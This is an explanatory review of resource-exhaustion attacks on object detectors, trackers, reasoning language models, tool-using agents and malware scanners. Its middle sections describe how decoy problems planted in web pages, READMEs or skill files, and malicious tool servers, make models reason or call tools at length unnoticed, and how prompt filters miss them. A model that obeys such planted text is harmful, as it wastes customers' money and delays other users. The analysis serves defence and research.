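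They first measured where processing time is spent. NMS takes roughly constant time up to a certain number of boxes, then grows with the square of that number. On small devices, the bottleneck is the GPU's computing power. Desktop GPUs have enough computing power, but the software moves data between the GPU and the main processor for each box, and that traffic becomes the bottleneck. Expensive hardware therefore doesn't remove the problem. The two strongest attacks pushed processing below 30 frames a second even on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The A100 slowed down more than a desktop card because other users were sharing its memory bandwidth.

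For n boxes, their model of the time is

αn²/S + βn/B < T − T_network

S is the speed at which the GPU compares boxes, B is the bandwidth between the two processors, and α and β are scaling constants. T is the time allowed per frame, 33.3 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, and T_network is the part of T that the network uses. The largest n that satisfies the inequality is the most boxes the device can process in time. The inequality is correct, but Wang and colleagues' formula for this maximum has a wrong sign, so that allowing more time would reduce the number of boxes.

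Phantoms are easiest to create in the background, because adding one to an area of sky or road takes a smaller change than adding one to an area that already contains an object. Underload therefore trains the detector on attacks directed at the background until the device can handle the number of boxes the detector produces under attack. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. Wang and colleagues give times of 13, 17 and 23 milliseconds for the three generations of YOLO they protected. The rate of 43 frames a second seems to describe the slowest of the three, since it is about 23 milliseconds per frame.

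But the training also makes the detector less accurate on ordinary pictures. The table gives a standard accuracy score out of 100, before and after the training, for two general picture collections (VOC and COCO) and one of driving scenes (BDD).

| Detector | VOC | COCO | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3t | 55.8, 48.5 | 36.5, 25.8 | 30.4, 18.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 73.3, 68.9 | 51.3, 43.6 | 50.7, 34.6 |
| YOLOv8s | 82.5, 72.6 | 57.7, 45.7 | 53.4, 39.3 |

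Wang and colleagues highlight YOLOv5s on VOC, which lost only 4.4 points, but that was the smallest loss of the nine. On driving scenes, where a delay is most dangerous, the detectors lost between a quarter and two fifths of their score. A car maker seems unlikely to accept that loss on every journey to protect against a rare attack. The training does help a great deal during an attack, because the phantoms ruin accuracy as well as speed. Under Overload, YOLOv5s scored 4.7 on driving scenes without the training and 26.5 with it.

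### Detectors without the overlap step

Newer detectors learn to propose one box per object, so they don't need NMS. In December 2024, Wang and colleagues thought such designs were still far too slow for small devices. By September 2026, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues had tested three of them, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, on a Jetson AGX Orin in *TrackFlood*. Their attack left the detector's own running time within 1% of normal at every strength they tried.

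The phantoms instead slowed the tracker, the program that runs after the detector. To follow other cars from frame to frame, a vehicle's tracker compares every new detection with every object it is already following, then finds the best overall matching. In one frame, the attack raised the number of detections from 7 to 40. If the tracker were following equally many objects, the number of pairs would rise from 49 to 1,600. In the worst case, finding the best matching takes time proportional to the cube of the number of objects. The tracker also keeps lost objects in memory for a while (30 frames in these tests), so phantoms from earlier frames can add to the load.

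The slowdown depends on how much the attacker may change the picture. Gu and colleagues computed one fixed pattern for each detector from 17 recorded drives and tested it on 593 frames from four other drives. In one test, each colour value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, a common limit for changes that people don't notice. With the ByteTrack tracker, total processing time then rose by a factor of 1.47 for YOLOv10, 1.18 for YOLO26 and 1.09 for RT-DETR, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With a limit of 32 steps, the factor for YOLOv10 was 6.9 and 62% of frames were late. Two other trackers slowed down by a factor of more than 13 and missed every deadline.

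The attack's relative effect on a fourth tracker, BOT-SORT, looks misleadingly small because BOT-SORT corrects for the camera's movement in every frame, which takes a long time whatever the picture contains. Reading a language model's weights hid the effect of a few extra tokens in the same way. The correction also leaves less time to spare before each frame's deadline. BOT-SORT missed some deadlines even under the weakest attack, and at 8 steps it had the longest delays of any tracker. When it was paired with YOLOv10, the slowest 1% of frames took 43 milliseconds or more.

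In their survey, Gu and colleagues note that engineers can't tell whether a system will fail just from the factor by which an attack increases a model's workload. They list what else matters, including how much spare time the system has, whether delays build up from one input to the next, and what the system does with a late answer. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SlowTrack, that raised the crash rate of a camera-guided driving system to 95%.

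In all these tests the attacker can alter the camera's picture digitally, and someone with that much control could also black it out. The advantage of a latency attack is that it may go undetected until the vehicle reacts too late. Researchers have also tried projecting patterns onto a scene, which needs no access to the camera.

Gu and colleagues' own defence for the tracker is the simple limit that Wang and colleagues distrusted. It largely brought the total time back to normal, but it also discarded a significant number of real detections when there was no attack. Where a limit is placed matters as much as its size. The survey distinguishes a limit on what enters an expensive step from a limit on what leaves it. A detector that reports at most 100 objects may still have compared thousands of boxes to choose them, so limiting its final list doesn't make the detector faster, though it would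 protect a tracker that uses the list.

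## Language models that reason before they answer

An attack on a model with early exits can only restore the computation that the exits saved. An attacker can add far more computation to a reasoning language model, which writes out its working before it answers, often in thousands of tokens. The length of that working depends on the input, so an attacker who controls part of the input can make it much longer without changing the answer. In tests, such attacks lengthened the reasoning by a factor of up to 46 and the output of agents that call tools by a factor of up to 658, though both figures are so high largely because the baselines were very small.

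### What a one-word verdict can cost

The text classifiers in the sponge experiments ran their network once and returned a label. Many companies now ask a general language model for the label instead, for example whether a comment breaks the rules of a forum. Like the translators, such a model runs again for every token it writes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

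C ≈ κ × (L_in + L_reasoning + L_answer)

where each L is a number of tokens and κ is the cost per token. In practice a written token costs more than one that is read, because the model reads its whole input together but writes tokens one at a time. Prices reflect this. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, a paper they have since updated with newer models, give $60 per million tokens read and $270 per million written for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. Reasoning counts as writing, even when the provider hides it from the customer.

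Suppose a service sends a model a 1,000-token text and wants a ten-token verdict. Assume the model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and writes 100 tokens a second.

| Reasoning tokens | Tokens written | Price of one verdict | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0.0021 | 0.1 seconds |
| 500 | 510 | $0.0071 | 5.1 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,010 | $0.0521 | 50.1 seconds |

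The service receives the same ten-token verdict in all three cases. With 5,000 reasoning tokens, that verdict costs 25 times as much as it does without reasoning and takes about 500 times as long to write. For a model that normally writes 500 reasoning tokens, the middle row is the right baseline, and the increase is then about 7 times in price and 10 times in time.

GPT-5 came close to this example in Kumar and colleagues' tests. On a set of murder mysteries, the attack increased its reasoning from about 1,030 tokens to 5,770, and its answers from roughly 10 tokens to roughly 30.

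### From delaying the end to prolonging the reasoning

The first attacks after the sponge paper targeted the end marker. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list NMTSloth (2022), which maximises the number of steps a translation model takes to write its output, and verbose images (2024), which do the same to models that describe pictures. Attacks on chatbots followed. Liu and colleagues describe one from 2024 that used gradients to find prompt endings that led to repetitive output, and another, Engorgio, that directly lowered the probability of the end marker. Both produce gibberish prompts that a simple filter can catch.

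Engorgio works poorly on recent models. Liu and colleagues tried its prompts on ten of them, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, without the access to model internals that the attack was designed to use. The models wrote 282 to 731 tokens on average, depending on the prompt length, compared with 1,158 in reply to ordinary factual questions.

With a reasoning model, the attacker no longer has to suppress the end marker, because the model keeps writing for as long as the problem seems to require. The problem doesn't have to be hard or even solvable. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning models kept repeating their reasoning when a question lacked a necessary premise, instead of declining to answer.

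Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that lead other models to reason at length. Running the victim model to score each puzzle would have been slow, since one query took 23 seconds at first and 191 seconds after the puzzles improved. So they trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the victim's internal values after it had read the puzzle. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions were only moderately accurate on a model the network had not been trained on (a correlation of 0.56), but the attacker mainly needs to know which of two puzzles leads to longer reasoning.

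The most effective version of the attack made the ten models write 18,759 tokens on average. Liu and colleagues describe this as six to seven times as many as for benign queries, which seems to be a comparison with the mean of two question sets. The attack drew 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions and 4.4 times as many as the trick questions. Ordinary problems from a 2024 mathematics competition drew 11,926 tokens, so an attacker could get nearly two-thirds as many tokens just by copying those problems. Random text similarly achieved much of the attack's effect on the text classifiers.

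The abstract also gives an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is the number of tokens generated divided by the number in the attacker's prompt. Gu and colleagues note that this ratio does not compare the attack with normal use. A one-line request for a long story would also have a high ratio.

Liu and colleagues then simulated a server where 10% of the prompts were attacks and the rest were factual questions, under four limits on response length. The last column below shows how many times as much computing time an attack prompt took as a factual question, as implied by the attack prompts' share of the total.

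| Limit on response (tokens) | Computing time used by attack prompts | Fall in ordinary requests served per minute | Approximate k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% | 3.4 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% | 6.8 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% | 12 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% | 16 |

The limit largely determines k, as the maximum output length probably did for the German translator. The two middle columns are not quite consistent. If attack prompts take 64% of the time, the server should handle about 64% fewer ordinary requests, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why the fall was only 50%. The simulated server used all eight of its GPUs for one request at a time. Commercial servers usually process many requests together, so the effect on other users could be quite different.

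### OverThink: decoys in the material a model reads

An attacker who types prompts into a chatbot can directly slow only their own requests. But many applications fetch web pages, documents or code and pass them to the model with the user's question. Kumar and colleagues consider an attacker who edits one of these sources to add a decoy, a problem unrelated to the question that takes a lot of reasoning to solve. The user still gets an ordinary answer to their question.

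Some problems that people find easier make better decoys. On average, three reasoning models used 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because they try again after each failed check. Most of their decoys are Markov decision process problems, in which the model calculates the long-run value of moving between a few states. A second language model proposes variants, and the search keeps those that produce the most reasoning.

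The planted text also has to get the model to solve the decoy without mentioning it. The model tended to ignore a simple instruction to solve the problem and hide the result. Kumar and colleagues had more success when the result affected some trivial detail of the answer. They wrote two kinds of decoy text, a general one that fits any document and one tailored to the subject of a particular document.

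They tested the general kind of attack on nine models with three question sets. FreshQA has factual questions, which they paired with long Wikipedia articles. SQuAD has questions about short passages, and MuSR has stories that require several steps of deduction. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens before and after the attack for six of the models.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
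|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570, 7,150 | 160, 7,440 | 1,300, 7,710 |
| GPT-5 | 560, 3,610 | 150, 2,940 | 1,030, 5,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450, 5,820 | 160, 6,120 | 1,180, 5,680 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550, 3,190 | 220, 4,450 | 380, 710 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340, 1,710 | 140, 2,870 | 670, 1,810 |
| Mistral | 1,050, 3,600 | 260, 3,490 | 800, 3,980 |

The headline 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens is for o1 on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, o1's increase is only 6-fold, although the attacked model reasons for about the same length in both cases. The decoy adds about 6,000 to 7,000 tokens whatever the question, so the factor is large when the question needs hardly any reasoning. A simple labelling task would be near the high end of the range.

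The price of a request rises by a smaller factor than the amount of reasoning, because it also covers the source text the model reads. Suppose an output token costs 4.5 times as much as an input token, as it does for GPT-5.5 Pro. On FreshQA, where o1 read more than 7,000 tokens per question, a 13-fold increase in reasoning would make a request about 4 times as expensive. On SQuAD, where the passages are short, the 46-fold increase would make it about 34 times as expensive.

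Kumar and colleagues report that the answers stayed correct, which is broadly true of the factual questions. Accuracy there usually moved by a few points in either direction, although Grok fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, eight of the nine models did worse under attack. The average loss was nearly 6 percentage points, and Claude 3.7 dropped from 80% to 66%. Each figure seems to rest on only about 50 questions, so any single drop could be chance, but drops in eight of nine models probably aren't. The answers rarely mentioned the decoy, and at least 93% of their content stayed on the user's question in every test of the general kind.

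The tailored attack produced more reasoning but was easier to notice. On FreshQA, its strongest form made GPT-5 produce 27.7 times as much reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 23.3 times as much, while their scores for staying on the question fell to 90% and 80%, respectively.

Decoys also transfer between models much better than sponge sentences do. Decoys tuned on one of three models increased the reasoning of the other two by a factor of 2.9 to 12. On DeepSeek-R1, decoys tuned on o1 even worked slightly better than those tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. This makes sense because a long calculation is long for any model that attempts it, whereas a sponge sentence relied on a quirk of one translator. Newer models were no more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7 wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens and Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900.

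Kumar and colleagues also hid decoys in files that coding agents read, such as a project's README or a "skill" file of instructions for a kind of task. Reasoning rose by a factor of 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code, about 4 in Codex and 10 to 13 in OpenCode, and all the resulting programs passed their tests. (The abstract gives a maximum of 17, but the highest factor in the results is 12.7.) Counting only reasoning understates the effect on Claude Code, whose other output also grew about fourfold with a poisoned skill file because it wrote extra programs to solve the decoy.

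### Defences against OverThink

Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts flagged none of the decoys. They check for forbidden content or attempts to hijack the model, and a decoy is just an arithmetic exercise.

Kumar and colleagues then used GPT-4o as a filter to remove everything irrelevant to the user's question from the source. This eliminated the extra reasoning caused by tailored decoys, but accuracy on MuSR fell from 60% to 30% (the paper's text says 40%) because the filter also cut facts needed to answer the question. With general decoys, the model still reasoned about six times as long as normal and answered no questions correctly. Perhaps the filter kept the decoy, whose text described it as essential, and removed the story.

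Paraphrasing the source worked better than the paper's verdict of "largely ineffective" suggests. Reasoning under the general attack fell from six times the normal amount to half the normal amount, and accuracy was 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. Tailored decoys still increased reasoning by half and left accuracy at 40%. The accuracies in this test are all multiples of 10%, so the samples may have been very small. Paraphrasing also requires a second model to rewrite every document, including the harmless ones.

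They suggest two further defences without testing them. One is to monitor the reasoning for work unrelated to the question. The other is to set the amount of reasoning in advance, using only the user's question, which the attacker can't edit.

OverThink assumes that the application will fetch the poisoned page. *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also covers how to get poisoned documents retrieved. In one test, its planted documents reached the model for 85% of the questions. The documents contained contradictions that GPT-5 tried to resolve at length, and token use rose about 13-fold on the paper's weighted measure. A filter that looks for unrelated puzzles would probably miss these documents, because the contradictions concern the question itself.

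### Agents that keep calling tools

A limit on output length restricts the resources one response can use, but an agent produces many responses for one task. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and decides what to do next. If each response is limited to M tokens and the agent takes n turns, the task can use up to nM output tokens.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents through a malicious tool server. The server reports that the job is still in progress and requests another call, with a long piece of filler in each call. After a set number of calls, it returns the correct result and the agent completes its task. An automated search improves the wording of the tool's messages.

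In tests on six models and two collections of tool-use tasks, agents wrote about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task when attacked and 87 to 1,298 otherwise. The factor of 658 comes from Mistral Large on one collection, which had the smallest baseline. The lowest factor was 66. The setup appears to have allowed six tool calls of at most 16,384 tokens each, or about 98,000 tokens per task, so the model that wrote the most came close to the limit. In 76% to 96% of tasks, the attack was triggered and the task still ended correctly, compared with 84% to 100% ending correctly without an attack.

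These tests also measured the effect on other users, which the Azure test could not. A server keeps a record of each conversation in GPU memory while the model writes. With 25 tasks running at once, these records normally filled less than 1% of the space reserved for them. Under attack they filled 35% to 74%, and a harmless job on the same server ran at roughly half its usual speed. Energy use rose 100- to 560-fold.

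All of these tests ran in a simulator with artificial tool results. More realistic tests have found much smaller increases. According to *Persistent Billable State* (2026), an attack called *Clawdrain* (2026) multiplied token use by 6 to 7 in a near-production installation of the agent OpenClaw with a paid model. *SkillBloat* (2026) poisoned skill files for coding agents, and its best attacks raised token use to an average of 5.4 to 10.2 times normal across four combinations of agent and model. On one very simple task, the price rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

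A tool can cause an agent to make extra calls even when its output is true. In *OverServe* (2026), an agent had access to a truthful status report on background work. When nothing was changing, the agent checked the report once and finished after 5 calls. When updates kept arriving, it checked 36 times and made 40 calls, eight times as many, and reached its limit of 40 turns in every run. With a different, generated pair of tool and prompt, the agent made 8.4 times as many calls and still passed the checks on its task, though that test had only two runs with updates and two without.

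Counting calls can understate the cost, because the model normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds c tokens, the total read over n turns is

c × n(n + 1)/2

The total reading is 15c for five turns and 820c for forty, or about 55 times as much for eight times as many turns. A server can avoid some of this by storing its work on the repeated part. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit the same growth without adding turns, by planting a large block of text in an early tool result so that it stays in the model's input for the rest of the task.

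### Who pays for the extra tokens

In the Azure test, Microsoft bore the cost of the extra output. Providers also bear this cost when they sell chatbot subscriptions at a flat rate. Liu and colleagues argue that a subscriber pays nothing extra for sending prompts that need long reasoning, and that an attacker could open many accounts to multiply the provider's loss.

This attack is expensive for the attacker when the provider charges per token. At $10 per million tokens, a response of 18,759 tokens costs about 19 cents, so a million such responses would cost nearly $190,000. The provider gets paid for the work, but other customers may still have to wait.

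A planted decoy moves the loss to customers, because the attacker edits a page once and everyone whose software reads it pays for the reasoning. The customer is often a small company that pays for its model by the token but charges its users a flat fee, so it can't pass the cost on. *Chatter Attack* (2026) adds another possible attacker, an untrustworthy middleman who tampers with requests while passing them to a model. Customers may find it hard to dispute the bill, because many providers show the number of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself.

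The provider also has less reason to prevent such an attack than one on its subscriptions, because it earns money from the extra tokens. Chen and colleagues count the attack as successful even if the agent finishes its task, because the wasted money is the harm. This definition makes sense here because a customer who checks only the answers will not notice anything wrong.

A token limit caps the loss on each request, but the customer may pay without getting a usable answer. Kumar and colleagues note that a model can use up its allowance on reasoning and return an incomplete or empty answer. In the worked example, a limit of 2,000 written tokens would stop the attacked request before it reached the ten-token verdict, at a price of $0.022, about three times the normal $0.0071. If the software retried twice and failed both times, the customer would have spent $0.066 without getting a verdict,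 more than the $0.0521 it would have cost to let the first attempt finish.

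## Windows executables that take long to classify

In their survey of attacks on security classifiers, Rosenberg and colleagues listed resource exhaustion among the gaps in the research. They wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before sponge examples reached security, and their example was a PE file that takes very long to classify. (PE stands for Portable Executable, the format that Windows uses for programs and libraries.)

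They mistakenly described sponge examples as an advance in computer vision. The large increases in energy use and latency came from language tasks, and sponge images had little effect. The mistake is understandable because the 2020 abstract gave a single range for both language and vision tasks.

Neural networks that read executables are modeled on image classifiers, and they too usually run once on an input of fixed size. They would have been the obvious next target if sponge images had really used up to 200 times the normal resources. Since sponge images did not, the extra work in a slow PE file probably has to come from a part of the scanner other than the neural network.

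### Clogging a queue, or getting one file through

An attacker could want a slow file for two reasons. One is to clog a scanner by sending many slow files, so that everyone else's files have to wait. The other is to infect a particular computer, which requires getting only one malicious file through. That can happen if the scanner runs out of time on the file and fails open, meaning that it lets through whatever it couldn't finish checking.

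Clogging needs no working malware, unlike evasion, the usual attack on these scanners, in which the attacker alters a malicious file until the classifier labels it harmless. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the altered file must keep its PE format, its ability to run and its malicious behaviour. These are hard to preserve. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a picture is still valid after any pixel changes colour, but changing one byte of a program may make it crash.

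Attackers who modify malware to evade a scanner need it to keep working. They can change only the parts of the file that don't affect how it runs, or they can change anything and run each variant to see if it still works. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020), the second method allows stronger attacks but takes much more computation. A file meant only to clog a scanner has to resemble a PE file closely enough for the scanner to process it, but it doesn't have to run on Windows or do any harm.

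Getting a malicious file past a timed-out check is harder because the file has to keep all three properties and also be slow to classify, and the attack only works on a scanner that fails open. However, the attacker doesn't have to fool the classifier, because it never returns a verdict. An attacker could also combine the two aims by sending a flood of slow files. If the scanner skips some of its work as a result, unmodified malware could get through.

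The damage also depends on where the scan runs. A slow file on a laptop mostly delays its owner. A company's mail filter or a vendor's cloud service scans files for many people on shared machines, so an attacker who wants to clog a scanner has reason to target mainly those.

### Parsing, features and decision trees

Many scanners first turn a file into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, and give only those to the model. A common format is EMBER, which researchers released in 2018 with a dataset of 1.1 million files. As Košťál and Jureček (2026) describe in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, EMBER counts how often each byte value occurs, measures how random the bytes are in a window that slides along the file, and collects statistics on readable strings. It also records the file's headers, its sections, and the functions it imports from other libraries.

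The byte counts and the sliding window require the same amount of computation for every byte, so the total depends on the file's size and hardly at all on its content. Rosenberg and colleagues note that executables range from several kilobytes to several gigabytes, roughly a millionfold difference, so size alone can greatly change the total. But a large file takes the attacker longer to send, and its size is easy to notice. A sponge example must require more computation than other inputs of the same size.

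The work of parsing a file depends on its content. A PE header contains the positions of structures such as the import table, and the parser has to follow them. Whoever built the file set those positions and the number of sections and imported functions it lists. A careful parser limits the work by checking such entries against the file's real size.

The newer EMBER2024 format also requires searching the file's strings for 76 text patterns. If a scanner implements these as regular expressions, it could be open to an ordinary algorithmic complexity attack. An engineer could check for this by timing each pattern separately. The slow code would run before the model, so retraining the model wouldn't help.

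EMBER's own model is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the file has more than a certain number of sections, and produces a score. The model adds up the scores. Suppose the model has 1,000 trees, an ordinary file goes through 12 tests in each, and the longest path in any tree has 20 tests. An ordinary file then needs 12,000 comparisons and no file can need more than 20,000, so the factor k is at most 1.7. Even 20,000 comparisons should take no more than a few milliseconds.

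An attack on the trees would also be hard to notice in the total. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues stress that the harm depends on how much of the system's total time the attacked step takes. Let s be the share of an ordinary scan that the model takes, and k_m the factor by which the attack slows the model. For the whole scan,

k = 1 − s + s × k_m

If the trees take 1% of the scanning time and the attack slows them by a factor of 1.7, the scan takes 0.7% longer.

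### Networks that read raw bytes

Other scanners skip feature extraction and feed the file's bytes straight into a neural network. The best known is MalConv. According to Demetrio and colleagues, it turns each byte into 8 numbers, divides the file into blocks of 500 bytes, and applies 128 pattern detectors to every block. It then keeps only the strongest response of each detector and classifies the file from those 128 values.

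Each detector has a second one that acts as a gate, so every byte takes about 8 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 multiplications, whatever its value. The original MalConv reads at most 2 MB of a file, which takes about 4 billion multiplications. It cuts off longer files and pads shorter ones with a special symbol. In a version that always pads to the full length, every file needs the same number of operations, and k is 1.

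An attacker might still try to reduce the zeros inside the network, as with images. One variant of another network that Demetrio and colleagues tested uses ReLU, which produces zeros, but Gu and colleagues note that standard GPU software generally doesn't skip them. On a chip that does skip them, the same limit would apply as for image classifiers.

The limit on length keeps the scanner's running time down but leaves any code past the limit unread. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a harmless 100 MB program with malicious code inserted near the end. If the scanner cuts off the file before that code, the part it reads is identical to the start of the harmless original, so no classifier could tell them apart. MalConv would read 2% of such a file, and the network with the ReLU variant, which stops at 100 KB, would read 0.1%.

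MalConv's designers can shrink the blind spot by having the model read more of each file. Its successor, MalConv2, reads up to 16 MB, which would take about 33 billion multiplications if the number per byte stayed the same. A GPU capable of ten trillion multiplications a second could in theory do them in about 3 milliseconds. A file of the maximum size may therefore require far more computation than a small one but still take little time to classify.

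### Files that the scanner has to run

Malware authors often pack their programs. Packing compresses or encrypts the real program and adds a small routine that restores it when the file runs. Many harmless programs are packed too. The packed part looks like random data to a scanner, which is consistent with a finding in Košťál and Jureček's summary of early work on evasion. Of all the changes tested with one tool, packing with the common program UPX worked most consistently.

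The scanner has to undo the packing to see what is inside. It may recognise the packer and reverse the packing directly. Otherwise it can emulate the file, which means running it on a simulated processor until the hidden program appears in memory. How long emulation takes depends on what the file does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish, so an emulator needs a limit on time or on the number of instructions. If most files take 50 milliseconds to emulate and the limit is 5 seconds, k can reach 100.

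In a traditional scanner, this is the closest equivalent to the translator's loop. But the emulator contains no machine learning, and a file that exhausted it would equally slow a scanner that only compared files with a list of known malware.

Some classifiers judge a file by how it behaves in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the program's calls to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or contact a website. A recurrent network then reads the calls one at a time, so its running time is proportional to the number of calls, which the program's code determines.

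However, the sandbox takes far longer than the network. The security company CrowdStrike says dynamic analysis, which means running a file and watching what it does, takes about 15 minutes or more. CrowdStrike gives this figure while advertising a faster product, but the order of magnitude is plausible. If a network needs a tenth of a second to read an ordinary list of calls, an attack that makes the list 100 times as long adds about 10 seconds to the sandbox's 15 minutes.

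A sandbox with a fixed running time also has a k close to 1, since every file takes the same 15 minutes. It is still easy to clog, because its load depends on how many files reach it. Ling and colleagues cite a figure from the antivirus company Kaspersky of 360,000 malicious files detected a day in 2020. Suppose a vendor receives that many new files a day and sends 1% of them, or 3,600, to a sandbox for 15 minutes each. The vendor needs 37.5 sandboxes running day and night. An attacker who adds 3,600 files that all end up in the sandbox doubles this load but increases the total number of files by only 1%. Sending the same file 3,600 times wouldn't work, because analysts usually start by looking up a file's hash, a kind of fingerprint.

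### Sending doubtful files to a costlier check

Because thorough analysis is slow, vendors reserve it for files that quicker checks can't classify. A network with early exits has the same structure, and the same formula applies.

*Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports measurements for such a system. Ransomware is malware that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment. The paper compares a version that used only conventional code to make the decision with one in which a language model also reviewed 31.1% of the 12,439 cases. Adding the language model raised the mean time per case from 0.111 to 6.639 seconds, and the slowest 5% of cases took at least 22.75 seconds, up from 0.218. F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, improved by 0.0041.

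If the conventional part takes about the same time for every case, the review adds (6,639 − 111)/0.311 milliseconds, or about 21 seconds, to each reviewed case. A reviewed case therefore takes roughly 190 times as long as one settled without the model, but only 3.2 times as long as the average case, because nearly a third of ordinary cases already get a review. The table shows how the 3.2 ratio would change if the system sent fewer cases to the model and each review still took 21 seconds.

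| Share of ordinary cases reviewed | Mean time per case | k for a case that always gets a review | Share of attack inputs needed to double the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.1% (measured) | 6.6 seconds | 3.2 | 46% |
| 10% | 2.2 seconds | 9.5 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.32 seconds | 66 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.13 seconds | 160 | 0.6% |

The cost per case, in the system's own units, rises much less than the time. The average went from 6.65 to 14.07, so a reviewed case would come to about 2.2 times the average.

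To exploit this, an attacker would need files that the first stage can't classify confidently. Producing them is probably easier than evading detection, because they only need an intermediate score and don't have to be malware, whereas an evasive file has to be malware that scores below the detection threshold.

Some systems learn when to use their expensive detectors. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a policy that chooses the next detector for each file and pays a penalty for the time that detector takes. For a running time t and an upper limit u, the penalty is

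C(t, u) = t if t ≤ 1, and min(1 + log₂ t, u) if t > 1

If u is high enough, a detector that takes 64 units of time has a penalty of 7 and one that takes 1,024 units has a penalty of 11, so a 16-fold increase in time raises the penalty by just over half. This makes sense during training, because a few very slow files shouldn't dominate what the policy learns. But u limits only the penalty, not the detector's running time, so on its own it wouldn't stop a detector that a hostile file had slowed down. The small increase in penalty would also do little to train the policy to avoid such a detector.

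### Language models that read code

Since about 2025, security companies have begun to give the hardest files to language models. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes one such system, which tries to reverse-engineer a file, or work out what the program does without its source code. Conventional tools first identify the file type and the parts worth examining, then reconstruct the control-flow graph, a map of the paths the program can take. A language model goes through the important functions one by one, calling other tools as needed, and records each finding in a log of evidence. It can use another tool to check its claims against that log before it gives a verdict.

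Almost every step depends on the file's content. A program with more branches has a larger graph, and one with more functions gives the model more to summarise. The model's output also determines which tools run and when the analysis stops. Microsoft did not publish the time or price per file.

Microsoft tested the system on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools could not classify and that were waiting for human experts. When the system called a file malicious, it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 26% of the malware. An expert would therefore still have to look at most of the files that it passed as harmless. Files that reach this stage can take up an expert's time as well as the model's, which matters because it is much harder to add experts than servers.

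Other projects have also published prices. *MalCVE* (2025) reports an average cost of about $0.03 per file, compared with $2 to $2.40 for two commercial services. *LAMD* (2025), which analyzes Android apps, reports $0.199 per app, from a total of about $1,800 for 9,046 apps. The model it used cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, so an average app must have taken between 330,000 and 1.3 million tokens. LAMD extracts pieces of code connected with suspicious functions, and its cost per app varies with the number of pieces and the number of suspicious functions the app calls, both of which the app's author controls. If the cost grows in proportion, an app with ten times the usual number of pieces would cost about $2.

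When a language model analyses executables, reading the code can cost more than writing the answer. In *MARS* (2026), a model makes separate claims about a file, and fixed rules turn these into a score. On five models, this method used 2.1 to 2.7 times as many output tokens as asking for a verdict directly, but only 8 to 15% more input tokens. The estimated price rose by a factor of 1.20 to 1.41, so output must have made up a small part of the original price, perhaps a sixth. For an analyser like this, a file with a lot of code to read would cost more than one that led to a long answer.

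Agents are less predictable. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) compares two ways for an analyst to use the same assistant. Asking one question at a time costs at most $1 or $2 a day. Automatic mode, in which the model keeps issuing commands until it has an answer, easily costs $7 to $10, or more without supervision. The Italian government's digital agency, AgID, had the same problem on a larger scale. Its *Analisi malware agentica* (2026) attributes the problem to the growing record of each session and concludes that relying on cloud models alone is hard for incident-response teams to sustain.

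Some designs deliberately repeat the analysis. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes four agents that analyse the same Mac program in turn, each with a different reverse-engineering tool. Each agent after the first must confirm or reject the previous agent's claims, which guards against the errors of any single tool. However, a program that leads the first agent to make many plausible but doubtful claims creates work for the other three.

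Ordinary software already varies enormously in how much there is to analyse. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes how the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild programs from their shipped files. The programs included a 292 KB sample of TinyTurla-NG, which gives attackers hidden access to a computer and has 1,041 functions, and the chat program Slack, which has more than 500,000, most of them from third-party libraries. An agent that examined every function would have nearly 500 times as many to examine in Slack. It can skip most of them if it can tell which ones belong to the libraries.

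Intezer advises software companies to protect their code with obfuscators, tools that make a program harder to understand without changing what it does. If many companies follow this advice, harmless programs will become slow to analyse as well. That would raise the average time needed to analyse a file and so lower k, but it would also make a deliberately slow file harder to recognise.

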